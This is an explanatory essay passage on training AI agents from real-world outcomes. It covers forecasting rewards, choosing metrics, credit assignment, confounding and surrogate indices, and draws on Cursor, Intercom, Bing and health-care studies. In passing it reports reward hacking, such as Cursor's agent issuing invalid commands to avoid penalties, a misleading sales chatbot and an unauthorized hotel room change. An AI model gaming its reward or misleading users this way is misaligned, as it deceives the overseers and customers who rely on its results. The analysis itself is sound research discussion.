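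Training a model to forecast real events can still go wrong if the questions give away their answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles, and many of the questions had this flaw. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for clues instead of weighing evidence.

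The update rule can also distort a good score. The standard version of GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at a task, divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 80% and the model's forecasts scatter closely around it. A small change in the forecast then moves the Brier score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it does if the event happens (the slopes are 2p = 1.6 and 2(1 − p) = 0.4). Dividing by the spread cancels this difference, so cases where the event doesn't happen count for a quarter of what they should. Training then pushes the forecast toward 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 94%. Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result and leave out the division.

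*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small trained model finished ahead of four larger commercial ones. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is too small to mean much, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten all five models. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues had kept only those whose market prices indicated an uncertain outcome, but the market price still scored 0.189. Training did improve calibration, and the model went from submitting an answer 79% of the time to nearly every time.

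These results show that a model can learn from outcomes to weigh evidence and state honest probabilities, without anyone grading its reasoning. They don't yet show a model reaching conclusions that no human forecaster would have endorsed. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of tournament results and other analyses, AI systems come close to the combined forecast of Metaculus users but trail professional forecasters. Mantic gives a more favorable account, in which the best systems matched the top humans in one major tournament.

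### When the argument holds

Forecasting suits this kind of training because it meets four conditions.

- The outcome arrives in time to learn from it.
- The record of the outcome is true.
- The outcome covers what matters.
- Failures are frequent enough to teach something and mild enough to survive.

Forecasting models can train on past questions whose answers are already known, so training doesn't have to wait for outcomes, and public events are fairly easy to verify. The model only has to give an accurate probability, and a wrong forecast in training does no harm. Unlike most agents, a forecaster doesn't affect the outcome it is scored on, so the record of a past event can be used to score any forecast of it. The exception is when people act on the forecast, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

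The accuracy of the record depends partly on whether anyone notices an agent cheating. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be noticed in Cursor's live training than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, they write, but real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but people disagree about whether the reward does capture what users want.

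Cursor's experience only partly supports the claim. Its agent learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring and do not mention user complaints. Real shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one until someone told them the facts. In Microsoft's simulated hotel, a database check caught an unauthorized room change that would have pleased the guest. Users probably do expose failures that visibly get in their way, such as code that won't run. But Cursor's training relies on reactions within about an hour, so it would miss a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

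Advice with effects ten years off meets almost none of the conditions. Suppose a thirty-year-old nurse asks an agent whether to retrain as a lawyer. The result arrives in the mid-2030s, long after the developer has replaced the model. Her salary will be on record somewhere, but it probably won't be linked to the conversation, and it is little guide to whether she likes the work. She can make such a change only once or twice, and she lives with the consequences of a mistake herself. Old cases help less than they do in forecasting, because they don't show how people would have fared in the careers they turned down. Simulated hindsight would at least remove the agent's reason to flatter her, but the simulator would have to guess how her career would turn out, whereas in the shop it could look up the answer.

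A sales agent comes much closer. Purchases happen within minutes or weeks, a payment system records them reliably as long as the agent can't enter orders itself, and most failed pitches cost the seller little. But sales don't measure what matters to the buyer. If the simulated shop had trained its chatbot on sales alone, a television sold with a false claim about its resolution would have earned as much reward as one sold honestly. Subtracting returns would penalize the false claim once the buyer noticed it and returned the television, but it would not penalize selling her an extended warranty she never needed or a working television she couldn't afford. The shop would have to decide whether those count as failures, so choosing the metric still requires human judgment.

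## Choosing the metric as a human judgment

Suppose the software company whose customer paid twice decides to reward its support agent for keeping subscribers. To turn that aim into a number, someone has to decide which event counts as keeping a customer, how long to wait before counting it, whose accounts to include, what to compare the result with, which cases to leave out, and how much of one benefit to give up for another. No one can find the answers in the account records, because the answers determine what to take from the records.

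### The event and the window

The company could count renewals, logins or closed tickets, and each count would include different people. A customer who has forgotten about her subscription renews but never logs in.

Companies that sell support agents disagree about when to count a conversation as resolved. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation its agent, Fin, resolves. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in frustration therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Zendesk, a competitor, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also has an AI model judge whether the reply was relevant, so its outcome metric depends partly on a model's judgment.

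These definitions matter for training as well as billing. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained its own support model using reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. The definition also affects how an experiment is interpreted. The company, now called Fin, delayed some replies by 5 to 20 seconds. Its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, discussed on the podcast Chain of Thought why slower replies produced more resolutions. Another podcast, The Experimentation Edge, reports that positive feedback also rose, probably because a short delay makes the agent seem to be working. That explanation may be right, but if a customer's silence counts as a resolution, some of the extra resolutions could be customers who got tired of waiting.

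Practical needs sometimes determine which event is used as the metric. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases because purchases were too sparse. Clicks are easier to learn from, but that doesn't mean advertisers care about them.

The period over which retention is measured can reverse which of two policies an agent learns to prefer. In a hypothetical example, one policy offers a free month to anyone who wants to cancel, while the other lets them cancel and focuses on helping the remaining customers set up the software.

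| Policy (invented figures) | Still subscribed after 30 days | Still subscribed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Free month | 90% | 50% |
| Setup help | 80% | 65% |

Suppose each policy handles half the customers, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each customer who stays. If the company measures retention after 30 days, the average reward is 0.85 and the free-month replies score 0.05 above it, so training makes them more likely. If it measures retention after a year, the average is 0.575 and the same replies score 0.075 below it, so training makes them less likely. Every figure in the table is accurate, and which policy the company trains depends only on the window it chooses.

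If customers left at a steady rate between the two dates, the policies would be even after about 164 days, so any shorter window would favor the free month. A company that might run out of money by spring could reasonably choose a 30-day window. The company has to judge for itself how much next year should matter.

Short measurement windows have misled large companies. Linden (2012), who worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-up ads won Amazon's A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed up for months, until Amazon could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue. Some Zendesk products let businesses change the window. For advanced messaging agents, businesses can extend it from the default of two hours after the first message to 72 hours (Zendesk, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*). Changing that setting could change an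 agent's success rate even if its replies stayed the same.

### The people, the comparison and the exclusions

The software company must also decide whether to weight every account equally or by how much it pays. Equal weighting counts a freelancer as much as a hospital with 2,000 users, while weighting by payment means the agent can neglect hundreds of freelancers to please the hospital. Neither average includes the agent's effects on people who are not customers.

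Even one person can be hard to count correctly. Zendesk treats a user's visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions, so if a customer gives up on the chat and phones instead, the chat may still be counted as a success. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, raises the same problem with Fin.

Whether an agent's result counts as good depends on what the company compares it with. Suppose 40% of customers who ask about canceling are usually still subscribed a year later, compared with 95% of those who ask how to add a colleague. An agent that keeps 50% of the first group has done better than usual. But if the company compares every conversation with the average for all customers, conversations about canceling lower the agent's score, and it gains by passing them to human staff. Comparing each customer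 with similar customers fixes this, but someone has to decide which customers are similar. If the company compares customers in poor districts only with each other, an agent that serves all of them badly will look average.

Choosing which cases to exclude from a metric also takes judgment, because exclusions can change the result. If 200 of 1,000 customers leave, retention is 80%. If the company excludes 60 of those who left because their payment cards expired, retention rises to about 85%. That exclusion is debatable, since a better agent might have sent those customers a reminder. Other exclusions are easy to defend, such as Meta's decision to leave out of its trial ads meant only to make a brand better known, since those ads aren't meant to get clicks.

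Excluding cases from a metric can create a loophole. Cursor originally discarded training cases in which its coding agent issued an invalid tool command. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor closed the loophole by counting those cases as failures. Intercom's billing rules contain a similar exclusion. If a customer goes silent after an answer, the conversation counts as resolved, but if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question, Intercom neither counts the conversation as a success nor charges for it. An agent trained under that rule might learn to ask questions or to avoid them, depending on how the company scored the abandoned conversations.

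### The exchange rate

An agent usually affects several things that people value, and a single reward has to weigh them against each other. Suppose a customer disputes a $30 charge and the company can't tell who is right. She would pay $240 if she stayed for another year, and a refund would raise the chance of that from 60% to 70%. The increase is worth $24 on average, less than the $30 refund, so an agent rewarded on revenue learns to refuse. If the company adds $10 to the reward whenever the agent gives a customer the benefit of the doubt, the refund is worth $34 and the agent learns to grant it. The $30 and the $240 appear in the payment records, but the company has to choose the $10 itself, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

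Intercom charges about ten times as much when Fin finds a qualified sales lead ($9.99) as when it solves a problem, so an agent rewarded on that income would be rewarded in the same ratio. Intercom may weigh the two quite differently in training. The reward Reid describes needs a weight for each of its parts: a model's estimate of whether the problem was resolved, the length of the answer, its use of bullet points and evaluations by other language models.

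### Spending in place of illness

A metric that seems sensible can do serious damage even when it is measured accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The tool made predictions rather than taking actions, but its developers also had to choose a metric. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but they trained the tool to predict the next year's medical spending.

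The tool predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and mistrust. Accurate predictions of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. At the score where patients qualified automatically for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

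The researchers also trained new predictors on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total spending and 26.7% when it was chronic illness. Each predictor found patients who accounted for more of its own target than the other predictor's patients did, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them.

Statistical tests can help compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased of three candidates: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. But researchers had to supply the candidates and choose racial bias as the problem to reduce.

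### A fault that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft (2012), describes an experiment in which a bug made the Bing search engine show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked more useful beside bad results. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug was a large improvement by short-term versions of those measures.

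Kohavi and colleagues knew the results were bad without looking at either number, but a program rewarded only for raising those numbers would have learned to make the results worse.

They looked for a better metric by splitting monthly queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's test criterion, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. A session is a run of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. They chose this metric because bad results might raise the number of queries at first. In an invented example, a user who has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each produces 20 queries. Bad results might raise this to 10 × 2.4 = 24, but if she later turns to a competitor for half her searches, it falls to 5 × 2.4 = 12. Kohavi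 and colleagues could not use the number of users, because the design of an experiment fixes the size of each group. Queries per session was ambiguous, since a low number can mean that people found the answer quickly or that they gave up.

### Limits and their prices

Kohavi and colleagues' advice on revenue is to raise it without harming measures such as sessions per user. Sessions per user then serves as a guardrail metric. A company can check guardrails before it releases a new version, as Cursor does, or build them into the training itself through *constrained optimization*. In its simplest form, the company looks for the policy π that solves

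maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected reward, J_C(π) is the expected amount of some cost, and d is the most the company will accept. For a support agent, the reward could be resolved tickets and the cost repeat contacts, meaning customers who have to write again. If there are m costs, each has its own limit. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine everything into one quantity, the *Lagrangian*:

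L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ₁(J_C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₘ(J_Cₘ(π) − dₘ)

Each λ is a *multiplier*, a number that cannot fall below zero. Training adjusts the policy to increase L, then raises the multiplier of any cost above its limit and lowers the multiplier of any cost below its limit. Repeating these steps pushes the policy back toward the limits whenever its costs exceed them.

At the solution, a limit's multiplier is the extra reward the agent could earn, per unit, if the company loosened that limit slightly. Suppose that for every 100 customers, a careful policy resolves 70 tickets with 10 repeat contacts, and a hasty policy resolves 80 with 18. If the limit is 12 repeat contacts, the best mixture uses the hasty policy for a quarter of customers and resolves 72.5 tickets. Switching entirely from careful to hasty would add 10 resolutions and 8 repeat contacts, so the multiplier is 10/8 = 1.25. Raising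 the limit to 13 would let the agent resolve 1.25 more tickets, for a total of 73.75. If the limit were 20, the agent could use the hasty policy for every customer and stay below it, so the multiplier would be zero.

Meta used fixed weights for its penalties on long ads and on drifting from the original model. A fixed weight sets the penalty for each unit of an unwanted effect but doesn't cap the total. A company can instead cap the total and accept whatever penalty is needed to stay within it. If an agent discovers a very profitable way to annoy customers, it will annoy many more of them under a fixed weight, whereas a limit would still hold, at least on average.

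But someone still has to choose 12 instead of 10 or 15, and decide which side effects to limit. The agent is not penalized for any side effect that the company does not list. A limit on the average also doesn't control which customers are affected, so all 12 repeat contacts could come from customers who write poor English.

Teams that use guardrails also have to decide how much evidence of harm or safety to require. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of their key metrics, running an experiment longer did not narrow the margin of error on the percentage change. A team that blocks only statistically significant declines can therefore miss real harm, but if it requires proof of safety, it will block many good changes. Guardrails and constraints make the judgment explicit and show some of its tradeoffs, but people still have to make it.

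### Arguing with a published number

Writing the judgment down as a metric may be valuable in itself, because a customer who thinks it unfair can dispute the definition. A rating system spreads the judgment over thousands of private ratings, which leaves her no single decision to challenge.

The health-care case gives this argument some support. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's manufacturer, it confirmed their findings in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined health with spending, and it cut one measure of the bias by 84%. Doctors had not compensated for the bad target, although they could see patients' records and decide whom to enroll. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each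 score would have given 26.9%.

However, the tool was already in wide use, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only because they had unusual access to its inputs, outputs and target. A single metric can be as hidden from outsiders as any rater's opinion. Its errors also repeat in every case, whereas raters' independent mistakes partly cancel out. When raters split evenly, the developer can at least see that the question is contested.

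Intercom publishes its definition of a resolution, and its customers contest it. On the company's forum, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, complains of paying for conversations in which Fin gave a wrong answer and human staff corrected it before the user could ask for a person. Intercom's current rules still count such a conversation as resolved if the user never asks for more help. Because the rule is public, bosbeest could criticize it precisely, but had no power to change it. The users whose silence counts as success have even less influence because they don't pay Intercom. The public rule also determines only what Intercom charges, while the weights in the training reward that Reid describes shape how Fin answers users.

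## Tracing delayed outcomes back to the actions that caused them

After a company chooses an outcome to measure, it still has to work out which actions caused it. Suppose the software company's support agent deals with one customer over four months. It takes about 200 actions, including answering questions, looking up invoices, issuing a refund and sending reminders. The customer then renews her subscription, which the company records as a single 1. Working out how much each action contributed to that result is the problem of *credit assignment*. A few actions may have helped, a few may have annoyed her, most probably made no difference, and she might have renewed anyway.

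An agent's run takes 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model trained on machine-checked tasks may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information.

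### One number for 200 actions

The update rule for a single reply extends to a long run by adding up the directions for all the actions:

g = (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

This is the *policy-gradient estimator*. T is the number of actions, s₁ is what the agent had seen when it took action a₁, and so on. R is the final result and b is the baseline, usually an average result. If the customer renews, R − b is positive, and training makes all 200 actions more probable, including the ones that annoyed her. The rule is still right on average, because an irrelevant action turns up about as often in runs that succeed as in runs that fail. The increases and decreases in its probability therefore cancel out, but this can take a large number of runs.

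Suppose an agent makes T choices per run, each between two options that it picks equally often, and only one choice affects whether the customer renews. The better option in that choice raises the chance of renewal from 45% to 55%. With a baseline of 0.5, each run pushes every choice by 0.5, toward the option taken if the customer renews and away from it otherwise. For the choice that matters, these pushes average 0.05 toward the better option. After n runs, the average push on each choice also has a random error whose square averages about 0.25/n, and across all T choices these squared errors add up to about 0.25T/n. Reducing this total to the square of the 0.05 signal, or 0.0025, takes about 100T runs. That is about 100 runs for an agent that makes one choice and 20,000 for one that makes 200.

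*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also derives that the estimator's variance grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. It proposes changing the model's weights at random once per run and moving them toward the changes that did well, which avoids crediting individual actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, but notes that longer tasks can still be harder to learn because their results may distinguish less well between good and bad runs.

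Waiting longer to measure an outcome adds noise, even if the agent takes no further actions. Suppose a good reply raises a customer's total spending by $2, and her weekly spending varies by chance with a standard deviation of $10. The variance due to chance is 100 over one week and 1,200 over twelve independent weeks, so detecting the same $2 increase takes twelve times as many customers. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) analyzes a simplified setting in which extra noise is the only effect of a longer horizon.

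Subtracting an average outcome, or baseline, reduces noise less in long runs, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with agents that search for information. Suppose success scores 1 and failure 0, and an agent succeeds half the time, so its baseline is 0.5. A failed search early in one run then cuts its chance of success to 10%. The best baseline for the rest of that run would be about 0.1, and the outcome minus that baseline, which multiplies the training update for each later action, would have an average square of 0.09. The average square would be 0.10 with no baseline and 0.25 with the fixed baseline of 0.5, so after the failed search the usual correction adds noise.

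A second model, called a *critic*, can supply a better baseline by estimating the chance of success at each step. PPO, the algorithm Meta used, includes a critic, but training is slow until the critic has learned to predict. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic on final results to score single actions, and reports success rates up to 4.1 percentage points higher across five agent benchmarks. Developers can also *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a number below 1 for each step of delay. This removes much of the noise but teaches the agent to neglect the slower effects of its actions.

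### How many customers a small difference takes

Even without dividing credit among actions, a company may struggle to tell which of two whole policies is better. Suppose one keeps 40.0% of customers and another keeps 40.5%. The usual formula for the number of customers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for 5% significance, so two equally good policies would produce a false alarm in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The bracket comes to 0.481 and the squared difference to 0.000025, so n is about 150,000 per group. If the second policy kept 45% of customers, about 1,500 per group would be enough. A half-point gain is worthwhile for a company with a million customers, because 5,000 more of them stay, but a company with 20,000 customers has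 almost no chance of detecting it.

Revenue is noisier than retention, because a few people spend a lot and most spend nothing. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. A typical retail campaign cost $0.14 per person. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, it had to raise sales by $0.35 per person. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. A trial with a million people in each group would usually detect an increase of that size, but one with 100,000 in each group would miss it 74% of the time.

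Most of the actual campaigns reached hundreds of thousands of people or more, but their results were still imprecise. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with losing half the money or making a 50% profit. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a 50% return from none. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to tell a 10% return from none. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the published version, concludes that an informative trial can easily require over 10 million person-weeks.

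The effect of cheap display ads is especially hard to measure because each ad needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself. An agent that handles all of a customer's requests probably affects her more. But the advertisers' problem was simpler in other ways, because they had only one treatment to evaluate and knew who had been randomly assigned to it.

### When the better policy looks worse

More data does not help if cases are not randomly assigned. Suppose a software company runs two versions of its agent, each handling 1,000 cases. Its routing software sends most simple questions to version A and most customers who are angry or have complicated problems to version B.

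| | Easy customers kept | Hard customers kept | All customers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Version B | 85 of 100 (85%) | 405 of 900 (45%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

B does better than A with both kinds of customer but looks far worse overall, because nine tenths of its cases were hard. This is *confounding*, in which something that influences the choice of action (here, the difficulty of the case) also influences the result. If training rewarded each case by whether the customer stayed, relative to the overall average of 62.5%, it would push the agent toward A's behavior. Adding a million more cases from the same routing software would increase statistical confidence in the wrong answer.

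The company can correct the table because it recorded which customers were hard. Zhang proves that when the record omits the relevant fact, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the agent phones half of its customers, for a reason that the log does not store, and every customer stays. The phoned half might have left without the call, while the others would have stayed either way. Or the phoned half might have stayed either way, while a call would have driven the others away. The log is the same in both cases, but calling everyone would retain 50 percentage points more customers than calling no one in the first case and 50 points fewer in the second.

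Confounding can also be much larger than the effect a company is looking for. Lewis and Rao imagine an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that yields $30 of profit, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the people chosen to see it were already 10% more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the effect of the ad. This is correct only if 10% means ten percentage points, which is a big gap for most products. But even a difference between 5% and 5.5% would be 30 times the ad's effect. They quote the president of comScore, a measurement company, who had called it "straightforward" to compare buyers who saw an ad with those who didn't, and reported improvements of 300%.

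### Leads that convert because someone called them

An agent's own decisions can create the confounding. A carmaker's model ranks people who have shown interest in buying, and its sales staff follow up with the top 10,000 each day. Suppose two people are equally interested, and each has a 2% chance of buying if left alone and 6% if a salesperson calls. The model ranks one near the top and the other 50,000th. Only the first gets a call, so people like the first buy three times as often, and the next version of the model learns to rank them even higher, although the calls caused the difference.

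*SalesLoop*, whose trial took place at such a carmaker, describes this problem clearly. Past conversions, it says, reflect both the buyer's intent and the salesperson's effort, so a model trained on them may favor people who are easy to follow up. But the reward it then proposes does not separate the two. A person who doesn't buy within 30 days earns the model nothing, and one who does earns

1/log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days to purchase/30)

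A sale on the third day counts as 0.9 if the buyer was ranked first, but only 0.09 if the buyer was ranked 1,000th. The model gets ten times the credit for sales where the staff were probably trying hardest, and their effort may well speed up the sale too. The system doesn't correct for how much attention each person received. In an offline test, removing the rank term lowered the share of buyers among the top 10,000 by 5%, but sales effort had helped produce the records used in that test, so the result can't show that the term helps the model find more interested buyers.

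The live trial is better evidence, because the carmaker randomly assigned salespeople to the new system or the old one. Favoritism within one group's rankings cannot by itself explain why that group sold more cars. The extra sales suggest that the whole loop was useful despite the flaw, but they don't show that it fixed the flaw, because the comparison model received no updates for 160 days and may have become outdated. In one province, the new system trailed by about 6% for the first 70 days. SalesLoop also credits its original ranking model with 7,220 sales to people whom the staff had not flagged, though that figure must include some who would have bought a car anyway.

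### Randomizing, and reweighting old records

The carmaker could break the circle by having its staff call some low-ranked people chosen at random. Setting aside 5% of its daily capacity would mean 500 calls a day to people the model ranks as poor prospects, which the staff might resent. Random selection removes confounding because it doesn't depend on how interested anyone is. However, it doesn't reduce noise, and the carmaker would have to continue it for as long as the outcome takes to arrive.

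A language-model agent already randomizes in a small way, because it draws its replies by chance and can record the probability of each. *Inverse-propensity weighting* uses such probabilities to estimate from old records how a different policy would have done:

V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the situation in case i, aᵢ the action taken, rᵢ the result, and μ the policy that produced the records. Actions that μ seldom took count for more, to make up for their rarity. In the table above, easy customers had a 90% chance of getting version A and hard customers a 10% chance. Each retained easy customer who got A therefore counts 1/0.9 times and each retained hard one 10 times, which gives A an estimated retention rate of (800 + 400)/2,000, or 60%. The same calculation gives 65% for B, so the better version now has the higher estimate.

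A's score with hard customers now depends on 100 people who each count ten times, so any luck in their results is also multiplied by ten. If the old policy took an action once in a thousand cases, one lucky result would weigh as much as a thousand ordinary ones. The problem is far worse in long runs, because the ratios multiply. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions, the run's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Analysts often cap the weights, or divide by their sum instead of by n. Both steps reduce the noise but introduce some bias. Weighting can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took, because the formula would divide by zero.

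In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of weighting to decide which riders should get coupons at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They sorted riders into eight groups by how recent, frequent and expensive their rides were. They then used 52 weeks of records to estimate how a coupon changed each group's spending and its movement into other groups. The best policy they computed within the existing coupon budget moved coupons from loyal riders to new and lapsed ones. They estimated that it raised the long-term value of customers by 19% over Lyft's past practice, and by 8% over a policy based only on immediate gains.

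The paper reports no trial in which riders received coupons under this policy. Ramachandiran and colleagues computed the gains from a model fitted to data from the following 16 weeks, using the same correction. If Lyft's staff had sent coupons for reasons missing from the data, such as a concert in town, both the policy and its test could be biased. The researchers acknowledge that weighting can't remove this bias and suggest a live experiment. Their "long-term" value also covers a fairly short period, because each week counts for 0.9 times as much as the week before. A ride a year from now counts for 0.4% as much as a ride today, and about 90% of the total weight falls within the first 22 weeks.

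The method suits Lyft's problem because there are only 16 combinations of rider group and action, each with plenty of data. A support agent can write so many different replies that almost none occurs twice, so there is little data on each one.

### Predicting slow outcomes from fast ones

A company that can't wait a year for each result may try to predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index* for this purpose. Using data on older customers whose long-term outcomes Y are known, the company fits a model that predicts Y from early behavior S and background facts X. The index is this prediction, E[Y | S, X]. The company then runs a short experiment on new customers and compares the predicted outcomes of those with and without the new policy. Suppose 70% of past customers who were still using the software in their fourth week stayed for a year, against 30% of the rest.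 If a new policy raises the share active in week four from 50% to 60%, predicted yearly retention rises from 50% to 54%.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this. Customers must have received the new policy at random, or in an equivalent way. The policy must affect the long-term outcome only through the measured early behavior. And early behavior must predict the outcome for new customers as it did for old ones. If the agent got people to log in during week four by sending daily reminders, the last two assumptions probably fail, and the predicted four points may not appear. Hidden causes may also affect both early behavior and the outcome. For example, people with more free time use a product more and keep it longer, so getting busy people to use it more might not make them stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust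 Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such causes can lead an analyst to approve a change that raises engagement but lowers retention.

The most encouraging test comes from the Boston Globe. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, randomly offered discounts to some of about 45,000 digital subscribers, cutting the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They trained one rule for targeting discounts on an index based on six months of payments and reading, and another on actual long-term revenue. The two rules performed about equally well, and the index did better than maximizing short-term results. They project that their approach, used in this experiment and a larger one, brought in $4–5 million over three years. But six months is a long time to wait for a training signal, and a handful of fixed offers is much easier to evaluate than a conversation.

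Netflix's results are more mixed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made after 14 days with the effects measured after 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the early predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial at 63 days. The high overall agreement may come largely from changes that had no clear effect at either date.

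*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants thought that early results rarely reversed completely, and that a metric's early value was often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. The exceptions involved content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. At the music service Pandora, analysts compared estimates from ordinary records with the results of a 21-month experiment on the number of ads, and some of the estimates had the wrong sign.

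These experts were describing changes that people had proposed, usually for reasons other than exploiting the metric. Reinforcement learning tries many behaviors and keeps whichever ones raise the metric, so an agent rewarded on early revenue may learn the aggressive selling where reversals are most common. It would be risky to assume that reversals will be as rare in training as they have been in product testing.

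### No second run

In a simulator, a developer can avoid most of this difficulty by restoring an earlier state and trying different actions from it. To learn whether a refund was the right move, she can restore a copy of the billing system to the moment before the refund, have the agent refund the customer in 50 runs and refuse in 50 others, and compare the results. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that she restores the same state each time and treats both sets of runs alike afterward. Giving the agent the same text again does not restore the state if the database has changed.

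An agent can't retry a conversation with a real customer from the same starting point, because the customer remembers the first attempt. This problem is central to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that replays exactly. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the code, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout on its site. Developers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects that to get easier as AI improves at programming. He sees no such way to practice building a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt may take months or years and changes the conditions for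 the next.

Patel's remedies aim to get more out of each real experience. One trains the model to predict, without its notes, what it would have predicted with all of them available after a long working session. This gives it feedback on every token instead of one number at the end. However, the model also learns any wrong conclusions it reached during the session, such as that its discount won the customer. Another remedy, which Patel calls dreaming and considers speculative, has the model build a simulation and practice in it. The simulation would have to be right about which actions cause which outcomes, and the company doesn't know that. In Patel's picture of late 2027, a user works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the training would again depend on someone's opinion.

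### The pull toward fast metrics

All these difficulties shrink if the company picks a metric based on something that happens often and soon after the action. Suppose 3% of the people who see an ad click on it, and 2% of those who click go on to buy. At the same power and significance as before, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 53,000 showings per group for clicks and about 2.7 million for purchases. With 100,000 showings a day, a team would need about a day for clicks and eight weeks for purchases, plus however long people take to buy.

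Meta's Jiang and colleagues settled for clicks for this reason, even though they used same-picture comparisons to limit confounding. *SalesLoop* can update its model only once a month because it waits 30 days for sales. Planned changes include learning from test drives and showroom visits, which would allow weekly or daily updates. Test drives are a sensible thing to count, but a salesperson can arrange one for someone who has no intention of buying a car.

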